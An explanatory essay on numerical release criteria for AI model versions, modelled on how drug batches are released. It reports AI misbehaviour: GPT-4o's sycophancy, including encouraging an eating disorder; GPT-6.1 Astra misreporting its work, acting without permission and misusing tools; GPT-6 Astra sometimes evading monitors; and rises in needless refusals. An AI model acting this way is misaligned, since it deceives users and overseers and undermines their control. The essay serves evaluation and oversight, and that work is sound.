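# Release criteria and rejection thresholds for value regressions between AI model versions

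## How drug batches and AI model versions are released

A release specification for an AI model is a written list of behaviours, with a test for each one and a limit that the result must meet before the developer releases the model. Drug makers have long used similar specifications. US rules dating from 1978 require them to test each batch of a medicine against written limits and reject any batch that fails. AI developers release new versions of their models several times a year, and a new version can have a value regression, meaning that it is more dishonest, more flattering or readier to help with harm than the version it replaces. Whether numerical limits could catch a value regression before release depends on how much of the drug makers' method also works for language models.

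### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as seeking human approval instead of giving better answers. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One user, posing as someone with an eating disorder, asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

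OpenAI did not intend to make the model sycophantic. Its updates combine many small training changes, which staff first test one at a time. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone. One of them added a new reward signal, a score that training uses to make highly rated responses more likely, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users' ratings can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If that is right, testing each change separately could not have revealed the problem, because it came from their combination.

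The combined model then went through review, where it generally looked good in offline evaluations, including those on behaviour. These are fixed sets of test questions that staff run before users see a model. Users also seemed to like it in the A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings and habits with those of other users. The A/B result was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, among other things, and feedback from the same buttons had just helped to train the model. A version that had learned to win thumbs-up would be expected to do well in the test.

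Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But they had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and some of them worried more about tone and style. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy either, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Researchers at the company were also studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

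OpenAI chose to launch the model because its metrics were good, despite a few people's unease. It later described the launch as "the wrong call". By Sunday, after two days of watching early use, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

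OpenAI promised afterwards to treat behavioural issues such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was proxy measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block launches.

A stricter rule for rejecting models would not have changed the outcome on its own. OpenAI already had tests that could block a launch, and the update passed them. The company had no test for this behaviour, and it had not decided beforehand how much the testers' unease should count against a good A/B result.

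### How a drug maker releases a batch

The Code of Federal Regulations, in *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacturing, Processing, Packing, or Holding of Drugs* (1978), defines a batch as a specific quantity of a drug, made under a single manufacturing order in a single production cycle, that is meant to have "uniform character and quality, within specified limits". The maker cannot test every tablet, because many laboratory tests destroy the tablets tested. It therefore draws a representative sample of units, picked at random or by some other rational method, that should accurately reflect the rest.

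To decide whether to release a batch, a drug manufacturer compares its test results with a specification. *Q6A Specifications* (2000), guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed with its European and Japanese counterparts, defines a specification as a list of tests, references to the laboratory procedures for them, and acceptance criteria, which are the limits or ranges that the results must meet. The manufacturer proposes the specification and must justify it, and the regulator approves it as a condition of approving the drug.

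A drug's assay measures how much active ingredient it contains. In an example from FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), the acceptance criterion is 90 to 110 percent, so a result of 89 percent is out of specification. Manufacturers must still formulate each batch with the intent of providing at least 100 percent of the labelled amount, so a firm that aimed for 91 percent would be breaking the rules even when its batches passed. The agency also advises caution over a result that is low but within the range.

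*Testing and release for distribution*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out what a firm must do before a drug batch leaves the factory. The firm must write down its sampling method and the number of units it will test, and establish and document the accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and reproducibility of its test methods. Paragraph (f) requires the firm to reject any drug product that fails its specifications or any other relevant quality control criterion. The firm may reprocess the rejected material, but the result must meet the standards before anyone can use it. A single bad reading leads first to an investigation, which may find a laboratory error. Once a failure is confirmed, good results on other tests do not offset it, so a perfectly pure batch with too little active ingredient still fails.

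The firm's quality control unit, the person or department that the firm has made responsible for quality, decides whether to release a batch. *Production record review*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires this unit to review and approve the production and control records before release. If a firm breaks the regulations, the law counts the drug as adulterated, and both the drug and the person responsible are open to regulatory action.

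FDA guidance describes the specifications used in final testing as one part of a larger control strategy, which also includes a validated manufacturing process, validated tests and checks on raw materials. Specifications confirm the quality of a drug that its developers have already studied at length. For some sterile products, the regulator lets the maker skip the final sterility test and release each batch based on the temperature, pressure and time of the sterilisation cycle, because those readings predict sterility more reliably than a test of the finished product.

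### What a model version is

A language model's responses are determined by a very large set of numbers called weights, which are set in two stages of training. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well across an enormous body of writing. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant. OpenAI says it starts post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from ideal responses written by people or existing models, and then uses reinforcement learning. In that step, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals are used to rate them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The choice and weighting of these signals shape the finished model's behavior, so a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could change how ChatGPT behaved.

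A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. The copy does not change, so a developer can test it and then serve exactly the same weights to the public. The candidate is the checkpoint the developer is considering for release. The incumbent is the version now in use, and it stays in service if the developer rejects the candidate. In April 2025, the GPT-4o update was the candidate and the earlier version of GPT-4o was the incumbent.

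An AI product includes a system prompt as well as the model's weights. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, written by the developer, that the model receives before the user's words. OpenAI made its repair that Sunday night by changing the system prompt, without retraining the model. The same checkpoint can therefore behave differently under different system prompts, and a test result holds only for the combination of checkpoint and prompt that the developer tested.

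In the spring of 2025 a candidate at OpenAI faced four kinds of check:

- offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness;
- hands-on sessions with experts, known inside the company as "vibe checks";
- safety evaluations, which could block a launch and dealt mostly with malicious users, with added tests for cyberattack and bioweapon risks in the most advanced models;
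- a small A/B test.

The list had grown by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use of a model, and regression tests that repeat jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) testers found in earlier rounds. Much of the document compares Astra with the incumbent model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a longer safety report, covers deception in coding work, obeying restrictions, and outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

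Astra did worse than Sol in one comparison. It was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and in adversarial tests it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI disclosed the decline and released the model, noting that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. A drug maker could justify a release this way only if the drug's specification set no limit on the property that had declined.

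### What counts as a value regression

A value regression is an unintended drop in how often a model behaves as its written ethical standard requires, comparing the candidate version with the incumbent. The term describes a change between versions, not how well the model behaves overall or how it compares with competitors.

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, according to Kanchwala in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Pearl (2026) in *OpenAI Cancels Release of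 GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, reported that the model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times tried to use outside tools even where that might be unsafe.

None of this was a loss of capability. GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Lost performance was the complaint in late 2023, when many users said GPT-4 had become lazy. They reported that it gave perfunctory answers, stopped partway through tasks, wrote only the skeleton of a program, or told users to finish the work themselves (recounted in the Chinese technology column 科技前沿记, 2026, *OpenAI修复GPT-4变懒与谄媚问题，具体措施有哪些？*). The evidence is mostly complaints, but it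 illustrates the difference between a loss of capability and a regression in values. A model that starts handing over half-written programs has become less useful, and if it reports them as finished, it has also become less honest.

Usefulness and good conduct can also conflict. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness, and Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and having it persist when it meets an obstacle. A model that persists will finish more jobs, some of them by doing things nobody authorised. Its capability scores may then rise partly because its conduct has regressed, so a developer cannot treat higher scores as evidence that conduct is sound.

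A deliberate change of policy is not a value regression, even if it lowers a test score. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company applies a more conservative boundary to accounts it judges to be higher risk, so GPT-6 Astra refuses them a broader range of cybersecurity help. A test that simply counted helpful answers would record a decline for those accounts, although OpenAI intended the change. This distinction only works if the developer writes down the new policy before testing the candidate. Otherwise, the developer could excuse almost any bad result as a change of policy.

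### The analogy and what it assumes

A model checkpoint corresponds to a drug batch, and an evaluation corresponds to the assay. In an evaluation, staff give the model a sample of situations and measure how often it behaves as the standard requires. The specification is a set of behavioural limits, such as a maximum share of sycophantic answers on a defined set of conversations. If a candidate fails its limit, the developer does not release it, and users keep the current model. The developer can train a rejected checkpoint further, much as a manufacturer can reprocess a batch, but the result is a new candidate and has to pass the tests again. Seven weeks after dropping GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI made its next attempt, publishing the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17.

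Drug testing relies on conditions that are easy to overlook because factories work so hard to maintain them. One is that the tablets in a batch are alike within known limits, so that a few can represent the rest. The equivalent condition for a model would be that its behavior in the sampled conversations is a fair guide to its behavior in all the others.

Drug makers also rely on a stable process. They have shown that their equipment and recipe produce the same product each time, so testing a new batch confirms what many earlier batches already suggested. An AI developer who reasons the same way assumes that training and use are steady enough for experience with past versions to be evidence about the next one.

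Finally, the test must be valid. The laboratory has documented how accurate its assay is and how closely repeated runs agree. An evaluation of honesty or sycophancy would need the same kind of evidence that it measures the behaviour it is named after and would produce the same result on the same model a month later.

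## Choosing which behaviours to specify and where to set the limits

A developer cannot count violations of "be honest" until it has decided what counts as one. Unlike the amount of active ingredient in a tablet, a model's behaviour has no physical unit, so the developer has to define one. It must choose the behaviour, the situation in which it might appear, what to count, the grader's rule and the limit. The grader is the person or model that judges whether a response meets the standard.

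### Turning a value into something countable

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, measures dishonesty with a test called MASK. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), testers first put the model in a scenario that gives it a reason to lie, and record its answer. They then ask separately what the model believes, and check whether the two agree. The table sets MASK beside an invented test for flattery.

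| Decision | Dishonesty, as in MASK | Flattery, an invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Asserting something that the model believes to be false | Endorsing a risky plan to please the user |
| Situation | A scenario that gives the model a reason to lie | A user wants to stop taking a prescribed medicine and asks for encouragement |
| Unit counted | One question, from a set of 1,000 | One conversation of up to ten turns |
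| Grader's rule | Fail if the model's beliefs are consistent and its answer explicitly contradicts them | Fail if the model supports the plan without naming its main risk |
| Limit | Fewer than 1 in 2 (xAI's limit in 2025) | At most 1 in 100 |

A small change to any row can alter the result. Under the MASK rule, a model cannot fail a question if it gives inconsistent answers about its beliefs. A model that answers inconsistently can therefore score as more honest than a consistent one that makes just as many false statements.

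The specification also has to name the mode, system prompt and languages to be tested. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives a dishonesty rate of 47 percent when the model reasons before answering and 63 percent when it does not, so the same weights can pass or fail a 50 percent limit depending on the mode. When xAI added a few sentences to the system prompt telling the model to be truthful, the rates fell to 21 and 54 percent. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that its earlier cards had reported refusal results for English prompts only, although the test set covered six languages.

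Choosing the behaviour is probably the hardest decision, because a word like "sycophancy" covers several habits. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports three measures of it:

- How often the model changes its answer when the user suggests a wrong one, for example that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen. This fell from 7 percent in Grok 4 to 4 percent in Grok 4.20.
- How often the model gives substantially different answers to two users who ask the same question but hold opposite beliefs, for example about aliens. This barely moved, from 36 to 35 percent.
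- How often the model validates a user's persistent delusions. This fell from 4 to 2 percent.

Whether Grok became less sycophantic depends on which of these behaviours one cares about. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive plans, behaviour closest to validating delusions. It might well have passed a limit on mistakes of the sodium bicarbonate kind. A value this broad needs several entries in the specification, each with its own limit.

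### Severity, and errors in both directions

Factory inspectors commonly sort defects into critical, major and minor, and a developer can sort a model's failures the same way. A critical failure, such as giving working instructions for making a nerve agent, could contribute to deaths or other irreversible harm. A major failure, such as reporting a software test that the model never ran, seriously harms or deceives someone who relies on the answer. Overpraising a poem would be a minor failure.

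Each severity class needs its own limit, because a pooled rate does not distinguish minor failures from critical ones. Thirty failures in 1,000 conversations is a rate of 3 percent whether the model overpraised thirty poems or gave out thirty nerve agent recipes. A developer might decide that one confirmed critical failure blocks a release, while major failures may reach 0.5 percent and minor ones 5 percent. Even if testing finds no critical failures, the true rate may be above zero, because no sample can rule that out.

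Some tests combine failures of different severity. In the self-harm test in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), a model fails if it helps a user to self-harm or if it refuses without directing the user towards help. Most people would call the first failure critical and the second major, yet xAI gives a single rate for both, 0.84 percent. Applying separate limits would require going back to the individual conversations.

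A specification also needs to limit both helping with harm and refusing harmless requests. Otherwise, a model that refuses everything would pass. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (February 2025) reports that, on a test combining text and images, GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers 99 percent of the time, the same as GPT-4o. But it avoided needless refusals only 31 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o and 96 percent for o1, another OpenAI model. A limit only on unsafe answers would miss this regression.

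Whether a change in behaviour counts as a regression can depend on the developer's written standard. One of xAI's biology tests uses questions that are not malicious but whose answers could help someone do dangerous work. Grok 4.5 refused 83.3 percent of the most sensitive ones and Grok 4.6 refused 90.7 percent. This increase is an improvement if the standard requires refusing such questions, and a regression if it requires helping legitimate researchers. The developer has to decide which applies before testing, because otherwise it could interpret either a rise or a fall in refusals as an improvement.

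### Three kinds of limit

Suppose a developer has chosen one behaviour and one test. Let *p* be the candidate's failure rate, *q* the incumbent's rate on the same test, and *a* the rate of a fixed early version, called the anchor. The developer can then set three kinds of limit:

- an absolute limit, *p* ≤ *L*;
- a limit relative to the incumbent, either as a difference, *p* − *q* ≤ *d*, or as a ratio, *p* / *q* ≤ *r*;
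- an anchored limit, *p* − *a* ≤ *D*.

The number *d* is the non-inferiority margin, the most a new version may worsen relative to the incumbent under the specification. These formulas refer to true rates, which a developer can only estimate, so applying them requires a statistical test.

An absolute limit protects users regardless of how the previous version behaved, but it doesn't catch regressions that stay below it. On MASK, dishonesty rose from 43 percent in Grok 4 to 49 percent in Grok 4.1 (46 percent without reasoning), which still passed xAI's limit of 50 percent. The sycophancy rate rose from 7 to 19 percent, and xAI had set no limit for it.

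A relative limit would pick up both changes, but it is easier for a new model to meet when the current model is bad. In xAI's automated audit, Grok 4 cooperated with misuse in 16 percent of the scenarios where it worked as an agent, Grok 4.1 in 24 percent and Grok 4.20 in 18 percent. Grok 4.20 is clearly better than Grok 4.1 but still slightly worse than Grok 4.

The choice between limiting the difference in failure rates and limiting their ratio matters most when failures are rare. A rise from 0.01 to 0.04 percent adds only 0.03 percentage points but quadruples the rate, while a rise from 40 to 44 percent adds 4 points but increases the rate by only a tenth. The ratio is also undefined when the incumbent's measured rate is zero, as it often will be for critical failures.

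### Drift over many releases

Small declines allowed at each release can add up. If each version may be 1 percentage point worse than the last, the tenth release may be 10 points worse than the original without any release breaking the rule. In general, a margin of *d* per release permits a total decline of *n* × *d* over *n* releases. Limits set as ratios compound, so a limit of 1.1 per release allows the failure rate to grow by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, over ten releases.

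Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. A trial shows that a new drug is not much worse than the current one, and the new drug then becomes the standard for the next trial. After several rounds, the approved drug can be clearly worse than the first. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked whether the same would happen with medical software that its maker keeps updating.

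One study simulated a diagnostic model and scored it on sensitivity (the share of sick patients it correctly flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). A new version was acceptable if it was no more than 5 points worse on either measure and better on at least one. The study then compared rules for choosing which older version to judge the new one against, running each simulation 50 times.

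In the first simulation, the maker repeatedly proposed versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Each step looked acceptable, but together they made both measures worse. In the second, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

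| Rule for approving a new version | Gradual decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 |

Comparing only with the last version let sensitivity fall by about 7 points in the first simulation. Comparing only with the first version prevented that but did badly in the second simulation, where the first version was soon out of date. Almost any new version could beat it, so the rule approved about 43 versions on average, including many that were worse than the ones they replaced. Only the rule that compared each new version with every approved version did well in both simulations. That rule also had a budget for mistaken approvals, which made its individual tests stricter.

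A fixed early version is therefore a good anchor only while models are not improving much. To make each candidate match every earlier release on a given behaviour, a developer could set *a* to the lowest failure rate that any released version has achieved, and move the anchor only when a new version does better. The lowest of many measurements is likely to be partly luck, so the developer should keep the checkpoint that achieved it and measure it again alongside each candidate, instead of relying on the old result.

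The strict rule slows improvement somewhat. Feng and colleagues simulated a maker whose every proposal was 4 points better than the version in use. Sensitivity averaged 0.753 over the whole period under the strict rule, and 0.771 when each proposal was compared only with the last version. It ended at about 0.80 under both rules.

The study assumes that the patient population stays the same over time. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), points out that such methods control errors only under that condition. The first study also concerns diagnostic software, where a patient either has the disease or does not, and dishonesty is harder to grade. But the drift comes from arithmetic, so it can occur wherever a developer repeatedly applies a margin to a moving standard.

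### Deriving a margin from harm

Nothing so far justifies a margin of 1 point, which is a round number. One way to choose a better margin is to estimate how much harm it would allow. If a product handles 100 million conversations a day, a rise of 0.01 percentage points in the failure rate across all of them means 10,000 more failures daily. That may be tolerable if the failures are overpraised poems, but it is hard to defend if they are dangerous medical advice.

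Most tests measure failures in a particular situation, so the calculation also has to include how often that situation comes up. If *N* is the number of conversations a day and *s* is the share in which the situation arises, a worsening of *d* produces *N* × *s* × *d* extra failures a day. Someone who decides that the company can accept at most *H* extra failures can turn this around to get the margin:

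*d* = *H* / (*N* × *s*)

On the self-harm test, the failure rate rose from 0.50 percent in Grok 4.5 to 0.84 percent in Grok 4.6. Suppose, for illustration, that a product has 100 million conversations a day and that one in a thousand, or 100,000, involves self-harm. If the company will accept 100 more failures a day, the margin is 0.1 percentage points. A rise of 0.34 points would mean 340 more failures a day, so the candidate would fail.

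The result is rough because test prompts are often harder than ordinary conversations, so the failure rate in real use may be lower, and because the company has to estimate *s* from its own records. But using the formula requires someone to choose *H* and defend it, an ethical decision that stays hidden when the limit is simply a round number. The resulting margins can be so small that only a very large test could check them.

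The right margin depends on the product as well as the model. xAI first released Grok 4.6 to programmers and office users, and planned to add it to its consumer apps later. Conversations about self-harm are presumably rarer in a coding tool than in a chat app, so the move to the apps would call for a tighter margin even with the same weights.

### The limits that laboratories have published

xAI is the clearest case of a laboratory putting numbers on conduct. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated August 20, set two "risk acceptance criteria" for releasing a system. It had to give dishonest answers to fewer than 1 in 2 questions on MASK, and to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI said that it planned to add more. It stated both numbers without deriving them from any amount of harm, and a limit that permits 49 percent dishonesty under pressure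 is very loose.

xAI broke this rule six days later, when it published a model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent, according to its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025). The company argued that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns" because it intended the model for coding and did not expect wide use as a general assistant. A post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, noted that xAI never directly acknowledged breaking its own rule.

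xAI's reasoning is not absurd. It amounts to saying that *s* is small, because few users of a coding tool will pressure it to lie. But the framework had no exemption for coding models, and xAI offered the argument only once it had the result. The card also says that people could use the model for general chat. And honesty matters in coding, where a model can misreport its own work, as GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly did.

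Grok 4 Fast followed in September. It scored 63 percent without reasoning, which was over the limit, and 47 percent with reasoning, which was under it. xAI advised developers who needed truthfulness to turn on reasoning and add an instruction to be truthful. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published in December, kept both limits.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30, contains neither number. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes the dishonesty rate as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". By then a limit of 50 percent was no longer useful, since Grok 4.5 scored 0.67 percent on a regraded version of MASK. xAI dropped the limit instead of taking the obvious next step of lowering it to something like 1 percent.

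xAI's 2026 framework takes much of its vocabulary from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to set acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models, and to leave a safety margin for uncertainty. xAI says it applies its criteria "incorporating a margin of security" before release, but it does not say how big the margin is, and its final decision also reflects "an overall judgment".

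A margin of security can change a release decision once it has a number. If xAI had subtracted 5 points from its old 50 percent limit, Grok 4.1 would have failed with its score of 49 percent. However, the Code has a narrower purpose than a specification for everyday conduct. The four main risks that xAI takes from it are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. xAI treats deception and sycophancy as warning signs for loss of control, so ordinary flattery could get much worse without reaching any threshold for that risk.

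Other developers have also published few numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta scored highest on defining how much risk it would tolerate, with 22 percent, followed by OpenAI with 16 percent and xAI with 13 percent. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity.

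Stelling and colleagues also report that no company set a measurable limit for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent, but xAI's limit of 1 in 20 on restricted questions appears to be one. Their scores cover written policies on catastrophic risk, so they provide little evidence of how a company handles flattery or everyday dishonesty internally.

They also found a fourth kind of limit, which is worse than the other three. The policies OpenAI and Anthropic had then let each company judge its safeguards partly against what competitors do. Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had already released a similarly dangerous model without them. This is a relative limit with a rival as the baseline instead of the incumbent. If several companies adopt it, their standards can fall together, as each cites the others to justify lowering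 its own.

### Grok 4.6 under different limits

Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, is a useful test case because xAI published its results alongside Grok 4.5's. The figures below are failure rates, so lower is better.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Change in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty (regraded MASK) | 0.67% | 1.90% | +1.23 | 2.8 |
| Harmful compliance (StrongREJECT) | 1.5% | 3.9% | +2.4 | 2.6 |
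| Standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% | −0.69 | 0.05 |
| Self-harm | 0.50% | 0.84% | +0.34 | 1.7 |
| Hallucination | 0.98% | 1.7% | +0.72 | 1.7 |
| Sycophancy | 0.01% | 0.04% | +0.03 | 4.0 |
| General harmful requests | 1.10% | 0.93% | −0.17 | 0.8 |

StrongREJECT is a suite of harmful requests, and the standard jailbreaks are a set of attacks that xAI collected from published and internal sources. Scores on two tests of resistance to misuse moved in opposite directions. xAI says in its summary that Grok 4.6 generally refuses more reliably than Grok 4.5, which is true of several tests in the card. The company does not explain the rise in dishonesty.

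With an absolute limit of 5 percent on each row, Grok 4.6 passes on every row. With a limit of 2 percent, it fails only on StrongREJECT, and its dishonesty result of 1.90 percent is just under the limit. It would also have passed xAI's old limit of 50 percent by a wide margin.

Absolute and relative limits give different results. If no rate may rise by more than 1 point, Grok 4.6 fails on dishonesty and StrongREJECT. If no rate may grow by more than half, it also fails on self-harm, hallucination and sycophancy. Failing it on sycophancy seems unreasonable when the rate is still only 0.04 percent. A sensible specification would apply the relative limit only above some minimum rate, or use an absolute limit for minor failures and a relative one for serious failures.

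The anchored limit adds nothing yet because the oldest comparable dishonesty result is from Grok 4.5, which is also the incumbent. Earlier Grok models were tested on the original MASK or a modified version of it. The limit would start to matter once a newer model became the incumbent. Suppose xAI released Grok 4.6 anyway and its successor scored 2.8 percent on dishonesty. The successor would pass a 1-point margin against Grok 4.6, even though it would be more than 2 points worse than Grok 4.5.

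The large improvement on standard jailbreaks does not change the outcome under any of these rules. As in drug testing, a good result on one test does not offset a failure on another. A developer can allow trade-offs, but before seeing the results it should write down how much improvement on one test makes up for a given decline on another.

It is harder to say whether xAI should have rejected Grok 4.6, because the card gives no sample sizes for these tests. If the dishonesty test had 1,000 questions, like the original MASK, failures rose from about 7 to about 19. If it had 150, they rose from 1 to about 3, which could easily be chance. xAI also corrected its dishonesty and self-harm results five days after first publishing the card, so a release decision based on the original numbers would have relied on incorrect results.

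### Whether numbers on ethics mislead

These details give some support to the objection that numerical limits on ethics are false precision. A figure such as "1.90 percent dishonest" depends on who wrote the scenarios, how the grader treats role-play and which system prompt was in place. Its second decimal place also means little when nobody outside the company knows the sample size. Developers can partly address this by stating the sample size and rounding to the precision it supports. They cannot remove the human choices, but a written specification lets others see and dispute them.

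The other half of the objection is that a number becomes a target. Developers will train the model until it passes, and its conduct outside the test may not improve. xAI's sycophancy results are consistent with this. The company trains its models against sycophancy, and Grok 4.20 resisted a user's wrong suggestion better than Grok 4 did, but it scored about the same on the test with pairs of users who hold opposite beliefs. This is weak evidence because the two tests may measure different habits, but it is a good reason to have several tests for each value and to keep some of them from the people who train the model.

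Releasing models without numerical limits has a poor record. OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the GPT-4o update before its release, but the company had not agreed how much weight to give their unease, so it could easily set it aside in favour of a good A/B test result.

Companies can ignore numerical limits too. xAI did so with Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025, but outsiders noticed. Anyone could compare the model's score of 71.9 with the limit of 50, as the critic on LessWrong did. Stelling and colleagues argue more generally that an explicit tolerance makes it visible when a company weakens its standards. Outsiders also needed no expertise to see that xAI's limit had disappeared by June 2026.

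The specification can also include testers' judgement. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised that testers' impressions could block a launch, and a developer could turn that promise into a rule. For instance, twelve named testers might spend a day with each candidate model, with instructions to look for flattery, dishonesty and pressure on vulnerable users. If two or more object in writing, the release stops until someone outside the product team has investigated. The threshold of two is arbitrary, but the rule lets testers stop a release for reasons that no benchmark covers.

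## Drawing the sample: how many conversations and from where

A developer can only estimate a candidate's true failure rate from a sample, so a bad model can pass or a good one fail by chance. The specification therefore has to set how many conversations to test, how many failures to allow and where the conversations come from.

### Accepting or rejecting on a count

Factories handle this problem with acceptance sampling. An inspector draws *n* items at random from a batch, counts the defective ones, and accepts the batch if there are at most *c*. For a model, the items are conversations, and a conversation is defective if it fails the grader's rule.

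If the true failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from an engineering handbook by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the probability of acceptance as a sum over *d* = 0, 1, …, *c*:

*P*(accept) = Σ [*n*! / (*d*! (*n* − *d*)!)] × *p*ᵈ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵈ

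Each term is the probability of exactly *d* failures. The product of the powers is the probability of one particular sequence with *d* failures, and the fraction is the number of such sequences.

Suppose a developer tests 500 conversations and accepts the candidate if it fails in two or fewer.

| True failure rate | Probability of acceptance | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | |
| 0.2% | 92% | Producer's risk: 8% |
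| 0.3% | 81% | |
| 0.5% | 54% | |
| 1% | 12% | Consumer's risk: 12% |
| 1.5% | 2% | |
| 2% | 0.3% | |

Plotting these probabilities against the failure rate gives the plan's operating characteristic curve. To mark the two risks on it, the developer has to name one failure rate it considers good and another it considers bad, here 0.2 and 1 percent. The producer's risk is the 8 percent chance of rejecting a model with the good rate, and the consumer's risk is the 12 percent chance of releasing a model with the bad rate.

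A model with a failure rate between those two could easily pass or fail. One that fails in exactly 0.5 percent of conversations passes 54 percent of the time, so this plan would be a poor way to enforce a limit of 0.5 percent. A pass also doesn't establish that the true rate is below 0.5 percent. Two failures in 500 is an observed rate of 0.4 percent, but the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 1.25 percent.

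A larger sample makes the curve steeper. NIST describes choosing the good rate, the bad rate and the two risks first, then searching by computer for values of *n* and *c* that satisfy them. To bring both risks in the example down to 5 percent or less, the developer would need about 920 conversations and could allow four failures. A language model can still produce that many conversations easily, but sampling becomes difficult when the limits on the failure rate are much lower.

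### When no failures are allowed

If a single critical failure is enough to block a release, *c* is zero. The formula then shrinks to (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the probability that all *n* conversations go well. To keep the consumer's risk at 5 percent, the developer needs

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

If a sample of *n* conversations contains no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. Supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

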